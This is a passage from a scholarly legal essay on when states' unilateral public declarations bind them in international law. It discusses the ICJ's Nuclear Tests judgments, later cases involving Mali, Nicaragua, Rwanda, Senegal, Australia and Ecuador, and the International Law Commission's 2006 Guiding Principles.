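Franck proposed nearly that. He argued that when a spokesman with apparent authority expressly commits a state to a future course of conduct, the state should be bound if other interested states "could reasonably assume that the statement constituted a commitment", without any inquiry into whether it intended to be bound. He welcomed the judgments and compared them with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court established its power to review laws but gave the claimant nothing. He wrote that governments need to be able to believe one another in an age when a misunderstanding could start a nuclear war. He also saw an immediate use for the rule, because Egypt was then willing to make binding commitments about Israel but not to sign an agreement with it.

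Franck's test does not fit the French statements well. The two states with the most at stake had said publicly that they did not understand those statements as a commitment. They had a tactical reason to say so, since they wanted their cases to continue. Franck thought the tactic had worked, because by insisting that the statements were inconclusive, the two states obtained a ruling that France could not later explain away.

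The absence of reliance troubled Franck. American and English courts will sometimes enforce a promise given for nothing in return, but they generally look for someone who has acted on it. If Australia and New Zealand had dropped their cases after reading the French statements, that would have been reliance, but they continued. Franck observed that only the Court itself had acted on the statements, by giving up the case. The decision therefore does not rest on estoppel.

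If reliance is what makes a promise binding, a state can withdraw it until somebody acts on it. On a strict reading of the judgments, however, the promise binds from the moment the state makes it. Franck admitted to "mild distress" at the thought that a state might remain bound by a promise it had withdrawn before anyone was worse off, though he wondered whether this was only an English-speaking lawyer's prejudice. States depend on each other so heavily that any specific promise is likely to affect others' plans.

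Franck gave an example of what the rule might make binding. President Nixon had told President Thieu of South Vietnam that the United States would "react vigorously" if North Vietnam broke the Paris peace accords with a new offensive. Thieu agreed to the accords partly for that reason. Franck considered Nixon's statement a binding legal undertaking, which Congress could not cancel by limiting what the president could do.

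Rubin was much more critical of the judgments. He counted only six of the fifteen judges as supporting the paragraphs that state the rule, because three of the nine who voted for the result (Forster, Gros and Petrén) had expressly declined to endorse the reasoning.

Rubin also thought that earlier practice did not support the rule. The Permanent Court of International Justice had treated declarations as binding in several cases, but governments had made them during the Court's own proceedings. Two other examples that scholars often cited, the Austrian and Laotian declarations of neutrality, came out of negotiations. The United States had rejected the view that Austria's declaration had legal force of its own. After Laos made its declaration in 1962, thirteen other countries formally recognised it and gave undertakings in return. Rubin also pointed out that several writers who accepted the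 legal effect of unilateral declarations thought that a later, inconsistent declaration would have just as much effect, which would let a state undo its promise by making another declaration.

Rubin concluded that supporters of the rule had to consider whether its burden was "too heavy for the international order to bear". One danger is that other states will use a government's public statements against it, and cautious governments may respond by saying less.

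### What can be said for the Court

McWhinney (1977), in *Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, a letter replying to Rubin, defended the judgments as pragmatic. He thought the interim order had been a political mistake. The Court had issued it by a narrow vote while its president and another important judge were ill. France had ignored the order and would probably have ignored a final judgment too. McWhinney quoted Judge Ignacio-Pinto, one of the majority, who feared that continuing the case could set off "a general flight from the jurisdiction of the Court".

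McWhinney conceded that three of the nine judges had not supported the reasoning, but he thought six votes were a respectable number for a new proposition on a court so divided about its role. He also disputed that the rule harmed the states whose statements the Court enforced, and thought the evidence showed that they had welcomed it.

Pragmatism explains why the judges wanted to end the case, but it does not alone show that France had bound itself. The judgment is better defended by what the applicants gained. In September 1974 Murphy could fairly say that Australia had nothing in law. After 20 December it had a judgment that France was legally obliged to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, an assurance Australian diplomats had failed to obtain in nearly two years. Franck thought that if the case had continued, the judges might have found that no rule prohibited the tests,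 or that Australia could not prove its injury. He also cited a January 1975 report in *Le Monde* that Australia's prime minister accepted Giscard's statement as binding.

France's later conduct also supports the Court's decision. France held no further atmospheric tests, and when the subject returned to the Court in 1995, French counsel centred their argument on a "commitment" that France had made in 1974. The commitment suited France by then because it covered only atmospheric tests, and France was testing underground.

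### New Zealand's return to the Court in 1995

The Court had allowed for the possibility that France would break its word. In paragraph 60 of the Australian judgment (paragraph 63 of the New Zealand one), it wrote that it was not its function to contemplate a breach, but that the applicant could ask it to examine the situation "if the basis of this Judgment were to be affected". France's withdrawal from the General Act would not by itself prevent such a request. This was valuable to the applicants because a new case would have required France's current consent to jurisdiction.

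On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of eight underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, starting in September. New Zealand filed a request under paragraph 63 on 21 August, and Australia and four Pacific island states asked to join the case. France carried out the first test on 5 September, six days before the hearings began.

The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995) records New Zealand's argument that its 1973 application had concerned radioactive contamination from tests of any kind. In 1974 everyone had assumed that underground tests were safe, but New Zealand said scientists now believed that repeated explosions had weakened Mururoa so badly that the atoll might split open and release its waste into the ocean. International environmental law had also developed, in particular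 through a 1986 convention on the South Pacific, and New Zealand said that France had to assess the environmental impact before testing. New Zealand argued that if the assumption behind the 1974 judgment was wrong, the basis of the judgment had been affected.

France denied that there was any case for the Court to hear. On the substance, it argued that its 1974 commitment had two inseparable parts, an end to explosions in the atmosphere and a move underground. In France's view, the move underground had satisfied New Zealand's claim, so testing underground as announced could hardly undermine the judgment.

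The Court dismissed the request by twelve votes to three. It accepted that paragraph 63 might open a special procedure, beyond the ordinary ones for interpreting or revising a judgment, but only if the basis of the judgment was affected. That basis was France's undertaking not to conduct any further *atmospheric* tests, and France had conducted none. The judges refused to reconsider whether New Zealand had wanted something broader in 1973, because the Court had settled the meaning of New Zealand's claim in 1974. They therefore could not consider the evidence about the atoll or the newer environmental law. They added that their order did not affect states' duty to protect the environment.

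Kelly, reporting for Reuter, quoted the French foreign minister as calling good sense the only winner. New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, replied that the Court had decided on "purely technical grounds". The Court did leave open whether underground testing was lawful. But the limit that defeated New Zealand had been in the French promise from the start, since France had announced underground explosions in its communiqué of 8 June 1974 and had not mentioned giving up nuclear tests.

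## Later statements the Court was asked to enforce

After the ICJ held France to remarks made at press conferences, other governments had reason to search their opponents' public statements for promises. In three later cases, the Court considered a news agency interview, a telegram and a speech to a UN body, and found no legally binding promise in any of them. It has given much more weight to assurances that states give it directly while a case is pending.

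### Mali's president and the frontier

Mali and Burkina Faso, both former French colonies, agreed on about 1,000 kilometres of their border and disputed the remaining 300. Fighting broke out in December 1974, when Burkina Faso was still called Upper Volta. Within two weeks, their presidents agreed to a mediation commission of four other African states, under the Organization of African Unity.

On 11 April 1975, while the commission was at work, Mali's head of state said in an interview with Agence France-Presse that a country of 1,240,000 square kilometres could not justify fighting over a strip 150 kilometres long. He added that even if the commission decided objectively that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital, "my Government will comply with the decision". Two months later the commission's legal experts proposed a frontier line.

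Burkina Faso later argued before a chamber of the ICJ, a smaller panel of judges, that the interview had bound Mali to that line in advance. If it had, the judges would not need to work out where French administrators had drawn the colonial boundary. Mali answered that its president's remark was "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences" and meant only that Mali would consider the commission's recommendations in good faith.

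Both governments accepted that the commission had no power to make binding decisions and had never finished its work. The chamber could have stopped there, since Mali had no decision to comply with. Instead, the International Court of Justice (1986) applied the 1974 test and asked whether Mali had intended to bind itself.

The president had not spoken during talks with Burkina Faso or addressed anyone in particular. The chamber thought it had to show "even greater caution" with such a declaration. This is hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Tests judgments, in which the Court treated France's decision to address the whole world as a sign of commitment. The difference may be that many states were concerned about fallout, whereas only Burkina Faso had an interest in a Malian promise about this frontier, and the president made his statement to a journalist rather than to Burkina Faso.

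The chamber's main argument was that Mali could have bound itself by agreement. Nothing prevented the two countries from accepting the commission's conclusions "by the normal method: a formal agreement on the basis of reciprocity". They had made no such agreement, so the chamber saw no reason to treat an interview as a substitute. It thought France had been in a very different position in 1974. France maintained that its tests were lawful, and the chamber found it difficult to see how France could have negotiated a settlement with Australia or New Zealand without weakening that claim. On this view, a unilateral declaration was France's only way to express an intention to be bound.

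This reasoning is persuasive for Mali. A government that has an ordinary way of binding itself and does not use it probably does not mean to be bound. An agreement would also have committed Burkina Faso to the same line. By binding Mali alone, the president would have risked territory without any assurance that Burkina Faso would accept an unfavourable result.

The chamber's account of France is weaker. States often settle a dispute while reserving their legal positions, as Denmark and Norway did over Greenland in 1924, and France could have tried the same. Instead it withheld the formal assurance its neighbours wanted, which by the chamber's own reasoning suggests it did not want a legal duty. The chance to negotiate an agreement is therefore good evidence that a state's statement was not a unilateral promise, but the lack of that chance does little to prove that it was one.

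Burkina Faso also relied on a communiqué of June 1975, in which it and Mali undertook to end their dispute "on the basis of the recommendations of the Mediation Commission". Mali pointed out that the same text provided for a technical committee to make further proposals, which would have been odd if the line was already final. The chamber found that the two countries had never agreed to treat the commission's conclusions as binding, and determined the colonial boundary itself.

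### Nicaragua's plan for elections

Six months earlier, the full Court had considered a much more formal text. In June 1979, as President Somoza's regime was collapsing in Nicaragua, the foreign ministers of the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted a resolution calling for a democratic government there, respect for human rights and free elections as soon as possible. On 12 July the five members of the junta that was about to take power sent the OAS Secretary-General a telegram from Costa Rica. They declared a "firm intention" to establish full observance of human rights and described a plan "to call the first free elections our country has known in this century".

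By 1985 the United States was supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's new government. The US Congress found that Nicaragua had formally accepted the OAS resolution and then flagrantly violated it. It linked American support for the contras to Nicaragua's "solemn commitments" to its own people, the United States and the OAS. Nicaragua had in fact held elections in November 1984. Seven parties took part, and three abstained because they considered the conditions unsatisfactory.

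The United States never argued in court that these broken promises justified helping the contras. It relied on self-defence and withdrew before the Court reached the merits. The International Court of Justice considered the promises anyway in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, to decide whether any of Nicaragua's conduct could legally justify countermeasures.

The Court first dealt with the objection that elections are a country's own business. It accepted that they normally are, but saw nothing to stop a state from agreeing with others to limit its freedom in this area. A state can therefore take on an international duty about a purely domestic matter.

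The Court did not think Nicaragua had done so. The foreign ministers had declared that the solution was "exclusively" for the Nicaraguan people to decide and had put forward their points as recommendations, so there was no formal offer for the junta to accept. The junta had also made clear that Nicaraguans would decide and conduct their own domestic policy. Free elections were part of its programme of government. The Court called the plan "an essentially political pledge", made to both the OAS and the people of Nicaragua and meant to benefit the people first.

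The junta's message created no legal duty because the junta had spoken of goals and plans, and its audience was largely domestic. New governments constantly tell their citizens what they intend to do, and sending a copy abroad does not make those plans a promise to other states. The form of the message cannot explain the result, since a written telegram from a country's entire incoming leadership to an international organisation is more solemn than a president's answer at a press conference.

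The International Court of Justice (1986) added that the United States could not have enforced the pledge even if it had been legally binding. Nicaragua's junta had made it to the OAS, which alone had the power to monitor it, and no breach of such a commitment could justify the use of force. The pledge did entitle OAS bodies to check whether Nicaragua was keeping it, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visited at the government's invitation and wrote two reports.

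### Rwanda's justice minister

In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sued Rwanda over armed activities on Congolese territory. It relied on several treaties, including the Genocide Convention, whose article IX sends disputes to the ICJ. But when Rwanda joined the convention in 1975, it had made a reservation to article IX, a statement excluding that article for itself.

The DRC argued that Rwanda had since withdrawn the reservation. It cited a 1995 Rwandan decree that withdrew all the country's reservations to international agreements. It also cited a speech that the justice minister, Ms Mukabagwiza, gave to the UN Commission on Human Rights on 17 March 2005, while the case was pending. After listing treaties that Rwanda had recently ratified, she said that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn".

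The decree failed because Rwanda had never notified the other parties to the convention. A state may decide at home to withdraw a reservation, but the withdrawal takes effect for other states only when they receive notice. The speech was also awkward evidence for the DRC, as Rwanda pointed out, since a minister has no reason to promise to withdraw reservations that her country gave up ten years before.

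Rwanda's broader argument was that a justice minister cannot bind the state at all. In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice confirmed that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind the state by virtue of their office, but noted that states increasingly authorise other people to speak for them in particular fields. A minister with a technical portfolio, and even certain officials, may be able to bind the state on matters within their competence. Human rights fell within the justice minister's competence, and she had said that she was speaking on behalf of the Rwandan people. The Court therefore refused to dismiss her statement merely because of her office. This widened the range of people whose statements could bind a state, although the Court said only that such a minister may do so "under certain circumstances", and did not list them.

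The problem was the statement's wording. In 2006 the International Court of Justice held that a statement of this kind creates legal obligations only if it is "made in clear and specific terms". The Court cited its 1974 judgments for this requirement, although in them it had observed only that such declarations are often very specific.

Ms Mukabagwiza had not mentioned article IX or the Genocide Convention. Her phrase could refer to any reservation to any treaty. The context did not narrow it much, because although she had been talking about human rights treaties, her examples included treaties on corruption, weapons of mass destruction and the environment. She had said "shortly" without giving a date. She was also giving a general account of Rwanda's human rights policy, which made it less likely that she was committing Rwanda to a particular duty. The Court concluded that she had made,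 at most, a very general declaration of intent.

The DRC faced a further difficulty, which the Court did not need to resolve. A clear promise to withdraw the reservation by a certain date might have obliged Rwanda to do so, but the reservation would have remained in place until Rwanda acted. The DRC needed the speech to confirm or complete a withdrawal, and the minister had spoken only of a future one.

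### Assurances given to the Court

States have bound themselves more successfully when judges asked them directly what they would do. In 2005 Belgium charged Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, with crimes against humanity and torture. Habré was living in exile in Senegal, and Belgium wanted Senegal to try him or extradite him. Belgium brought a case against Senegal in February 2009. In April it asked the Court to order Senegal to keep Habré under its control until final judgment, because remarks by Senegal's president made Belgium fear that Habré might be allowed to leave.

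During the hearings, Judge Greenwood asked about a possible assurance from Senegal. According to the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2009), Belgium answered that a solemn declaration by Senegal's representative could make Belgium's request unnecessary. The declaration had to be clear and unconditional, and it had to guarantee that Senegal would take every measure needed to keep Habré in Senegal. Belgium also wanted the Court to include the declaration in the operative part of its order, which states the decision.

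The *Joint declaration of Judges Koroma and Yusuf* quotes the reply of Senegal's co-agent, Demba Kandji. Speaking on his government's orders, he switched into English for Greenwood's benefit and said that Senegal "will not allow Mr. Habré to leave Senegal while the present case is pending". The statement covers one person and one forbidden event, and the duty lasts only while the case is pending.

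On 28 May the Court refused Belgium's request. Expatica's *UN court dismisses Belgian bid to force Senegal to hold Chad's Habre* reported that the Court's president, Hisashi Owada, cited the "formal assurance" Senegal had given several times during the hearings. Senegal had also told the judges that Habré had no valid travel documents and was under surveillance. The Court used the assurance mainly as evidence that there was no urgent risk, and did not include the promise in the operative part, as Belgium had wanted it to. Stabroek News' *World Court declines to keep Habre in Senegal* (2009) described the ruling as a setback for Belgium. The setback was mild, because Belgium had obtained the declaration it had said might be enough.

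Australia gave a more qualified assurance in 2014. In December 2013, its intelligence officers had seized documents and data from the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in an arbitration against Australia. Timor-Leste asked the ICJ to protect the material. Australia's Attorney-General then undertook in writing that no part of the government would see it for any purpose connected with the Timor Sea, related negotiations, the arbitration or the ICJ case. He made an exception for national security.

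In its order of 3 March 2014, the Court wrote that it must presume a state that has made such a commitment will comply in good faith. The judges thought the undertaking greatly reduced the danger to Timor-Leste but did not remove it, because officials who read the documents under the security exception might pass on their contents. They therefore ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and to ensure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage.

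By 2024 the Court was describing such assurances in the language of the Nuclear Tests cases. That April, Ecuadorian police forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president of Ecuador. Mexico asked the Court for an order protecting its premises and archives, and Ecuador promised the Court to protect them and let Mexico clear the buildings. In its order of 23 May, the Court recalled the 1974 rule, presumed Ecuador's good faith and refused Mexico's request because the matter was no longer urgent.

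Senegal's assurance, like Ihlen's in 1919, was an authorised reply to a specific request. Assurances given to the Court also last only as long as the case, so a state commits to little by giving one. If the state broke its assurance, the other side could go back to the same judges, because the Court's rules allow a new request when the facts change.

### Why France was bound

The Court held France to its public statements but did not hold Mali to its own, although the president of each country had spoken. The speaker's rank therefore does not explain the difference. Publicity does not explain it either, since Mali's president spoke to an international news agency and Rwanda's minister, whose statement the Court also found not binding, spoke at the UN.

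The Court could read four months of French statements together, whereas Mali's interview and the Rwandan speech were single remarks. France was also talking about one identifiable activity, and other governments could easily tell whether it had stopped. The Rwandan minister's words could have covered dozens of treaties.

France made its statements about the tests while two states were suing it over them, so the statements worked much like Senegal's assurance. Mali's president, by contrast, spoke eight years before his country's case began, and the Rwandan minister spoke during her country's case but about something else.

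The cases also differed in how much enforcement would have burdened the state that made the statement. The judges did not give this as a reason, but they were less willing to find a promise in loose wording when the claimant hoped to gain more from it. In 1974 the Court held France to a policy that France had already chosen. Burkina Faso tried to use an interview to settle a territorial dispute, and the DRC relied on half a sentence to bring a genocide case against Rwanda in a court whose jurisdiction Rwanda had refused. Congress went further and used a telegram about elections to defend support for an armed rebellion.

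## The International Law Commission's ten principles of 2006

The International Law Commission adopted its ten Guiding Principles in August 2006, six months after the ICJ ruled on the Rwandan minister's speech. It had spent nine years working on a general account of when such statements bind a state. The principles are the nearest thing to an official summary of the law, but they are shorter and much looser than the text the Commission had planned.

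### Why there were no draft articles

The Commission proposed the subject to the UN General Assembly in 1996, and a working group set out the case for it a year later. According to the International Law Commission (1997), states often acted alone intending to produce legal effects, and this mattered more as they gained new ways to broadcast their positions. The group also argued that judgments and scholarly writing offered enough material, and that clear rules would make international relations more predictable. The Commission appointed Víctor Rodríguez Cedeño, a Venezuelan diplomat, as Special Rapporteur, the member who studies a topic and proposes texts to the others. It hoped to finish a first draft of a set of articles by 2001. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties had begun as articles of this kind.

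Rodríguez Cedeño proposed seven articles in 1999 and a revised set of five in 2000, but the International Law Commission adopted none of them. According to the Commission's official timeline, his sixth report covers only the recognition of states and similar acts, the seventh and eighth collect examples of state practice, and the ninth proposes guiding principles instead of articles. The General Assembly asked governments for information every year from 1999 to 2005.

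The variety of unilateral acts was part of the difficulty. Recognising a new state, protesting at a neighbour's law, waiving a claim and promising to stop weapons tests are all unilateral acts, and few rules apply to all of them. Some members thought this ruled out draft articles. Alain Pellet, who later chaired the working group, disagreed. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2525th meeting* (1998), he argued that these acts differed from one another no more than a bilateral air freight treaty differs from the UN Charter, and that the Commission had still managed to codify the law of treaties. He thought states needed a definition because they were performing unilateral acts without knowing it.

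Others worried about how a definition would affect ordinary diplomacy, and Rodríguez Cedeño had given them some reason to. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2524th meeting* (1998), he said when introducing his first report that an apparently political act, made outside negotiations and without formalities, could still contain legal elements that bound the state, and that courts would have to interpret what the state had intended. The next day Nabil Elaraby, an Egyptian member, said it would be unacceptable for a state to be estopped by a statement to the Security Council whose legal consequences it had not foreseen.

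Bruno Simma, a German member who later became an ICJ judge, warned that even guidelines might be counterproductive by creating a "straitjacket" for states. He liked unilateral acts because states could word them however they pleased, as long as they realised the consequences might be unwelcome. He expected draft articles to be too general to be effective. At best, he said, they could warn politicians against being too explicit about their intentions.

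Many governments had similar concerns. *Eighth report on unilateral acts of States* (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2005) recorded that delegates from Germany, China, Canada and other countries wanted any definition to leave states room for their political acts. A year later, *Ninth report on unilateral acts of States* (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2006) noted that the United Kingdom still wanted the Commission to drop the topic and that the United States doubted anyone could codify it. Even Pellet had reminded his colleagues that states must remain free to make political statements without worrying that they might be accepting legal commitments.

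The International Law Commission (2006) settled on principles as a compromise, explaining that both the difficulties and the value of the topic had become apparent. It attributed some misunderstandings to differences between legal cultures. Some lawyers think a legal act requires an express will to be bound, while others think any conduct that produces legal effects is enough.

The principles prescribe no form of words, and a government can avoid being bound by wording its declaration vaguely, so they are not the straitjacket Simma warned of. But the principles leave so much to the circumstances of each case that they offer less certainty than the working group had hoped for in 1997.

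### When a declaration binds

Principle 1 concerns public declarations that show a state's will to be bound. Principle 3 requires any assessment of their legal effects to consider their content, all the factual circumstances and the reactions of others. Principle 7 requires clear and specific terms, calls for restrictive interpretation where the scope of the obligation is in doubt, and gives most weight to the text, read with its context.

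The International Law Commission requires clear and specific terms, a test the ICJ had just applied to the Rwandan speech. But in its comment on the French statements, the Commission says that a series of declarations may bind a state even if none of them would have done so alone. These positions are in tension, because if no single statement was clear enough, it is not obvious how the series could meet the requirement.

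The Commission's commentary on these principles refers several times to King Hussein of Jordan's speech of 31 July 1988. He told his own citizens that Jordan was dismantling its "legal and administrative" links with the West Bank, which Jordan had absorbed in 1950 and Israel had occupied since 1967. The king referred to the wish of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) for a Palestinian state. An Arab summit had recognised the PLO in 1974 as the sole legitimate representative of the Palestinian people.

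Rodríguez Cedeño reported that the speech surprised the PLO, which nevertheless eventually accepted Jordan's share of responsibility for running the territory. The PLO proclaimed a Palestinian state in November 1988, and the 95 states that recognised it that year accepted that the PLO was responsible for the West Bank. The US Secretary of State, George Shultz, objected that only negotiation could settle the territory's status. Jordan did not afterwards claim the right to speak for the territory.

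The king's speech and the Nicaraguan junta's plan for elections were both addressed mainly to people at home. But the king gave up a claim immediately, whereas the junta described what it meant to do later. After the king's speech, other governments and the PLO acted as though Jordan had given up its claim, and Principle 3 makes those reactions relevant. In 1974 the Court gave little weight to reactions, since it held France to a promise that Australia and New Zealand both said they had not received.

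### Who can speak for the state

Under principle 2, any state can bind itself by a declaration, but principle 4 requires the speaker to have the authority to do so. In line with the ICJ's judgment on Rwanda, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this authority by virtue of their office, and other representatives may be authorised to bind the state within their own fields.

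It is hard to say whether a promise binds a state whose own constitution did not allow it. The Commission's main example is a note about Los Monjes, a group of islets off the Guajira Peninsula that Colombia and Venezuela had been discussing. In 1856 the government in Bogotá published a contract to exploit several islands, including Los Monjes. When Venezuela objected, Bogotá replied that "Los Monjes" was a typographical error for "Los Mangles".

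On 22 November 1952 Colombia's foreign minister recounted this history in a note to the Venezuelan ambassador and declared that Colombia did not oppose Venezuelan sovereignty over the islets. The ambassador replied the same day that his government fully agreed. Years later, petitioners asked Colombia's Council of State, its highest administrative court, to annul the note. They argued that the country could change its borders only by a treaty that Congress had approved. The council at first held that only an international court could rule on the matter, but in October 1991 it annulled the note. Colombia's foreign ministry had opposed the annulment, arguing that international law governed the note.

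The International Law Commission observed that Colombia had not challenged the commitment at the international level, despite the domestic ruling. King Hussein's speech raised a similar problem because Jordan's constitution prohibited the transfer of territory. Later Jordanian laws, however, confirmed what he had done.

These examples support the view that a government may rely on a foreign minister's word without studying his country's constitution, as Anzilotti had argued about Ihlen. They are not strong evidence, though, because both governments chose to keep their word, so neither case shows whether a state could invoke its constitution to avoid being bound. For treaties, article 46 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Rodríguez Cedeño discussed this article at length in his ninth report, but the Commission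 put no equivalent into the principles. Colombia's note may also be part of an agreement, since it came out of talks and received a matching reply.

### Form and addressee

A state may make a declaration orally or in writing (principle 5) and may address it to the whole international community, particular states or other entities (principle 6). Form still matters as evidence of the state's intention. Rodríguez Cedeño thought that an informal oral remark shows this intention less clearly than a diplomatic note or a speech to an international body.

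The Commission's examples of a promise to a single state include Cuba's offer of vaccines to Uruguay. Uruguay asked to buy meningitis vaccine from Cuba in December 2001, when relations between the two were very bad. In April 2002 Cuba's foreign minister declared that Cuba would send the doses at once as a gift. Cuba owed Uruguay money, and Uruguay did not want a gift from its debtor. It rejected the donation, treated the shipment as a purchase and had its central bank deduct the price from Cuba's debt. Cuba's central bank refused to recognise the deduction, so the two banks recorded different amounts for the debt.

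Rodríguez Cedeño described the question as unresolved in 2005. His account relied on information from Didier Opertti Badán, a member of the Commission who had been Uruguay's foreign minister during the quarrel. Cuba held that its declaration took effect as a donation whatever Uruguay thought. This view follows the 1974 judgments, under which a promise needs no acceptance. But it is odd to say that a state owns a gift it has refused. Rodríguez Cedeño suggested that the refusal might alter the legal effects of Cuba's declaration without making it any less unilateral.

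Switzerland's promises to the United Nations are a better example, although lawyers discuss them less. In 1946 a member of the Swiss delegation said that Geneva would give the UN the same privileges as earlier international institutions. That August the head of the Federal Political Department extended the promise to the Swiss authorities in general in a press release. The Swiss government repeated it to parliament in 1955. In 1979 the department's lawyers confirmed that the August 1946 statement was binding and entitled the UN to the best treatment Switzerland gave any international organisation. Few of the Commission's examples include such a plain admission by the state that made the promise.

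### What a declaration cannot do

Principle 8 makes a declaration void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule of international law that states may not set aside even by agreement, such as the prohibition of genocide. The Commission took this rule from the law of treaties. Rodríguez Cedeño had also examined error, fraud, corruption and coercion as grounds of invalidity, but the principles cover none of these. It is therefore unclear whether a promise is valid if a minister made it at gunpoint or on the basis of forged documents. A court would probably apply the Vienna Convention's rules by analogy.

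Under principle 9, a state cannot impose obligations on others by its own declaration. Other states take on obligations only to the extent that they clearly accept them. The Commission illustrated this with President Truman's proclamation of 28 September 1945, in which the United States claimed jurisdiction and control over the natural resources of its continental shelf, the seabed that slopes away from its coasts under the high seas. The proclamation left navigation in the waters above free, but it would have required other states to keep their drilling rigs off the shelf.

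Strictly speaking, no state accepted Truman's proclamation. Other states copied it instead, and Mexico claimed its own continental shelf a month later. By 1958 a treaty gave coastal states rights over their shelves, and in 1969 the ICJ called the proclamation the starting point of the law on the subject. The new customary rule eventually bound other states, as did the treaty for its parties. The proclamation therefore illustrates principle 9 well, but it has little to do with promises, since Truman was claiming a right for his country and gave up almost nothing.

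### Withdrawing a promise

Principle 10 turns the Court's 1974 remark about arbitrary reconsideration into a rule against arbitrary revocation. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on three factors: any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far those owed the obligations have relied on them, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed. The International Law Commission described the list as open-ended.

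A government sets the terms of its own promise. It can promise something for ten years, or until a treaty enters into force, and the promise then lapses without revocation. It can also reserve a right to withdraw on six months' notice, and withdrawing under that clause would hardly be arbitrary. However, if it reserves the right to cancel at any moment for any reason, a judge may well conclude that it never intended to be bound.

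Reliance depends on what other states have done. If a neighbour has closed its own AI testing laboratory because a minister promised to share her country's results, it has a much stronger complaint than a state that merely welcomed her speech. This factor is harder to apply to a promise made to all states (*erga omnes*). If only one state out of 190 has relied on the promise, the principle leaves unclear whether it stays in force for everyone or only for that state.

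The Commission linked changed circumstances to article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which sets strict limits. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. An election or a higher bill for testing would not normally be enough. Principle 10 is worded less strictly than the commentary because it refers to the "extent" of the change, and a state that wanted to revoke its declaration would point this out.

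Principle 10 gives states less freedom to revoke a declaration than some governments wanted. Rodríguez Cedeño recorded that El Salvador and Georgia thought states could revoke unilateral acts, while South Korea would have required the consent of the other states concerned. Germany thought that any abstract rule would be meaningless. In 1960 Gerald Fitzmaurice, then preparing the Commission's work on treaties, had suggested that a state could withdraw a declaration at will unless it had called the declaration irrevocable, but would have to compensate others for certain losses they had suffered by acting on it. His rule would have been easier to apply than a test of arbitrariness, but it would also have made it easier for states to escape most promises by paying compensation.

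The rules for withdrawing a declaration also differ from those for leaving a treaty with no exit clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that a party to such a treaty may not leave, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the party must give twelve months' notice. Principle 10 contains no such presumption and no fixed notice period for a declaration with no exit clause. The government needs a defensible reason to withdraw and must take account of those who relied on the declaration. Giving notice would still be wise, because in 1984 the ICJ said that good faith requires a reasonable time for withdrawing from declarations of indefinite duration that accept its jurisdiction, and Rodríguez Cedeño considered that judgment relevant to other unilateral acts.

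This leaves states somewhat freer to end a unilateral promise than a treaty, which seems right because the other parties to a treaty have usually given something in return, whereas those who benefit from a declaration may have given nothing. Rubin took a slightly weaker view in 1977, when he saw no reason why declarations should be harder to terminate than treaties.

There is hardly any state practice to test these rules against. One of the few episodes in the ninth report concerns Japan's policy of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons. In 1981 Prime Minister Zenko Suzuki indicated that Japan would let ships carrying nuclear weapons pass through. After an outcry, he told the press that Japan would refuse permission. Public opinion kept the policy in place, and nobody had to decide whether it was also a legal obligation.

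### Intention, expectations and thin evidence

In the preamble, the Commission conceded that intention and expectations are hard to separate, and accepted that informal conduct and even silence can bind a state. It then limited the principles to "formal declarations" that a state makes with the intent to produce obligations. This limit is circular, because a lawyer who wants to know whether a statement was intended to bind must apparently answer that question before the principles apply.

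The limit also excludes many of the difficult cases. France's defence minister, for example, was answering questions on television and at a press conference, which few people would call making a formal declaration. Expectations still matter under the principles, because principle 3 mentions reactions to a declaration and principle 10 mentions reliance on it. Rodríguez Cedeño had gone further in his eighth report, writing that a declaration sometimes has legal effects despite an apparent intention to the contrary, if the circumstances let the addressee conclude in good faith that the state was bound. The principles do not include that conclusion.

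Several members had wanted the Commission to cover estoppel, which is the usual way of protecting such expectations. James Crawford and Ian Brownlie argued in 1998 that the Commission should not leave it out because courts used it so widely. Rodríguez Cedeño thought estoppel depended on how another state had reacted, whereas a declaration bound its maker from the start. The distinction is reasonable in theory, but a government deciding what to say at a press conference needs to know about both risks.

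Another problem with the drafting of Principle 1 is that, read literally, it might require a declaration to be public to be binding. But Ihlen spoke in private, and Colombia sent its note only to Venezuela. The Commission replied that these were not counter-examples because they concerned relations between two states. Treating publicity as evidence of an intention to be bound would have been simpler.

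The sample behind the principles was small. Rodríguez Cedeño studied eleven examples and counted only three in which an international court had reviewed the conduct. One was about long silence over a map, which he did not regard as a unilateral act in the strict sense. Another was Ihlen's answer, which may have been part of an agreement. Neither doubt applies to the third, the French statements. He also conceded that the nuclear powers' security assurances, another of the eleven, might be merely political.

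### The standing of the principles today

The principles are not a treaty, so their authority depends only on how accurately they state the law. The General Assembly added little to that authority in December 2006, when it took note of the principles and commended their dissemination but did not adopt them as law.

Texts of this kind can still be very influential. Bordin (2014) argued that codifications which never become legislation help make international law clearer and more consistent, but raise a problem of legality when they present new rules as existing ones. *The ILC's New Way of Codifying International Law* describes the Commission's recent tendency to restate existing practice and doctrine in non-binding form instead of trying to shape future practice. Most of the ten principles fit that description because they follow ICJ judgments closely, but principle 10 fits it less well. The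 Court had ruled out arbitrary withdrawal, but the Commission assembled the list of factors itself, without a decided case in which a state had tried to revoke such a promise. A government lawyer can cite principle 4 or 5 with almost as much confidence as a judgment, but should present the factors in principle 10 as a sensible proposal.

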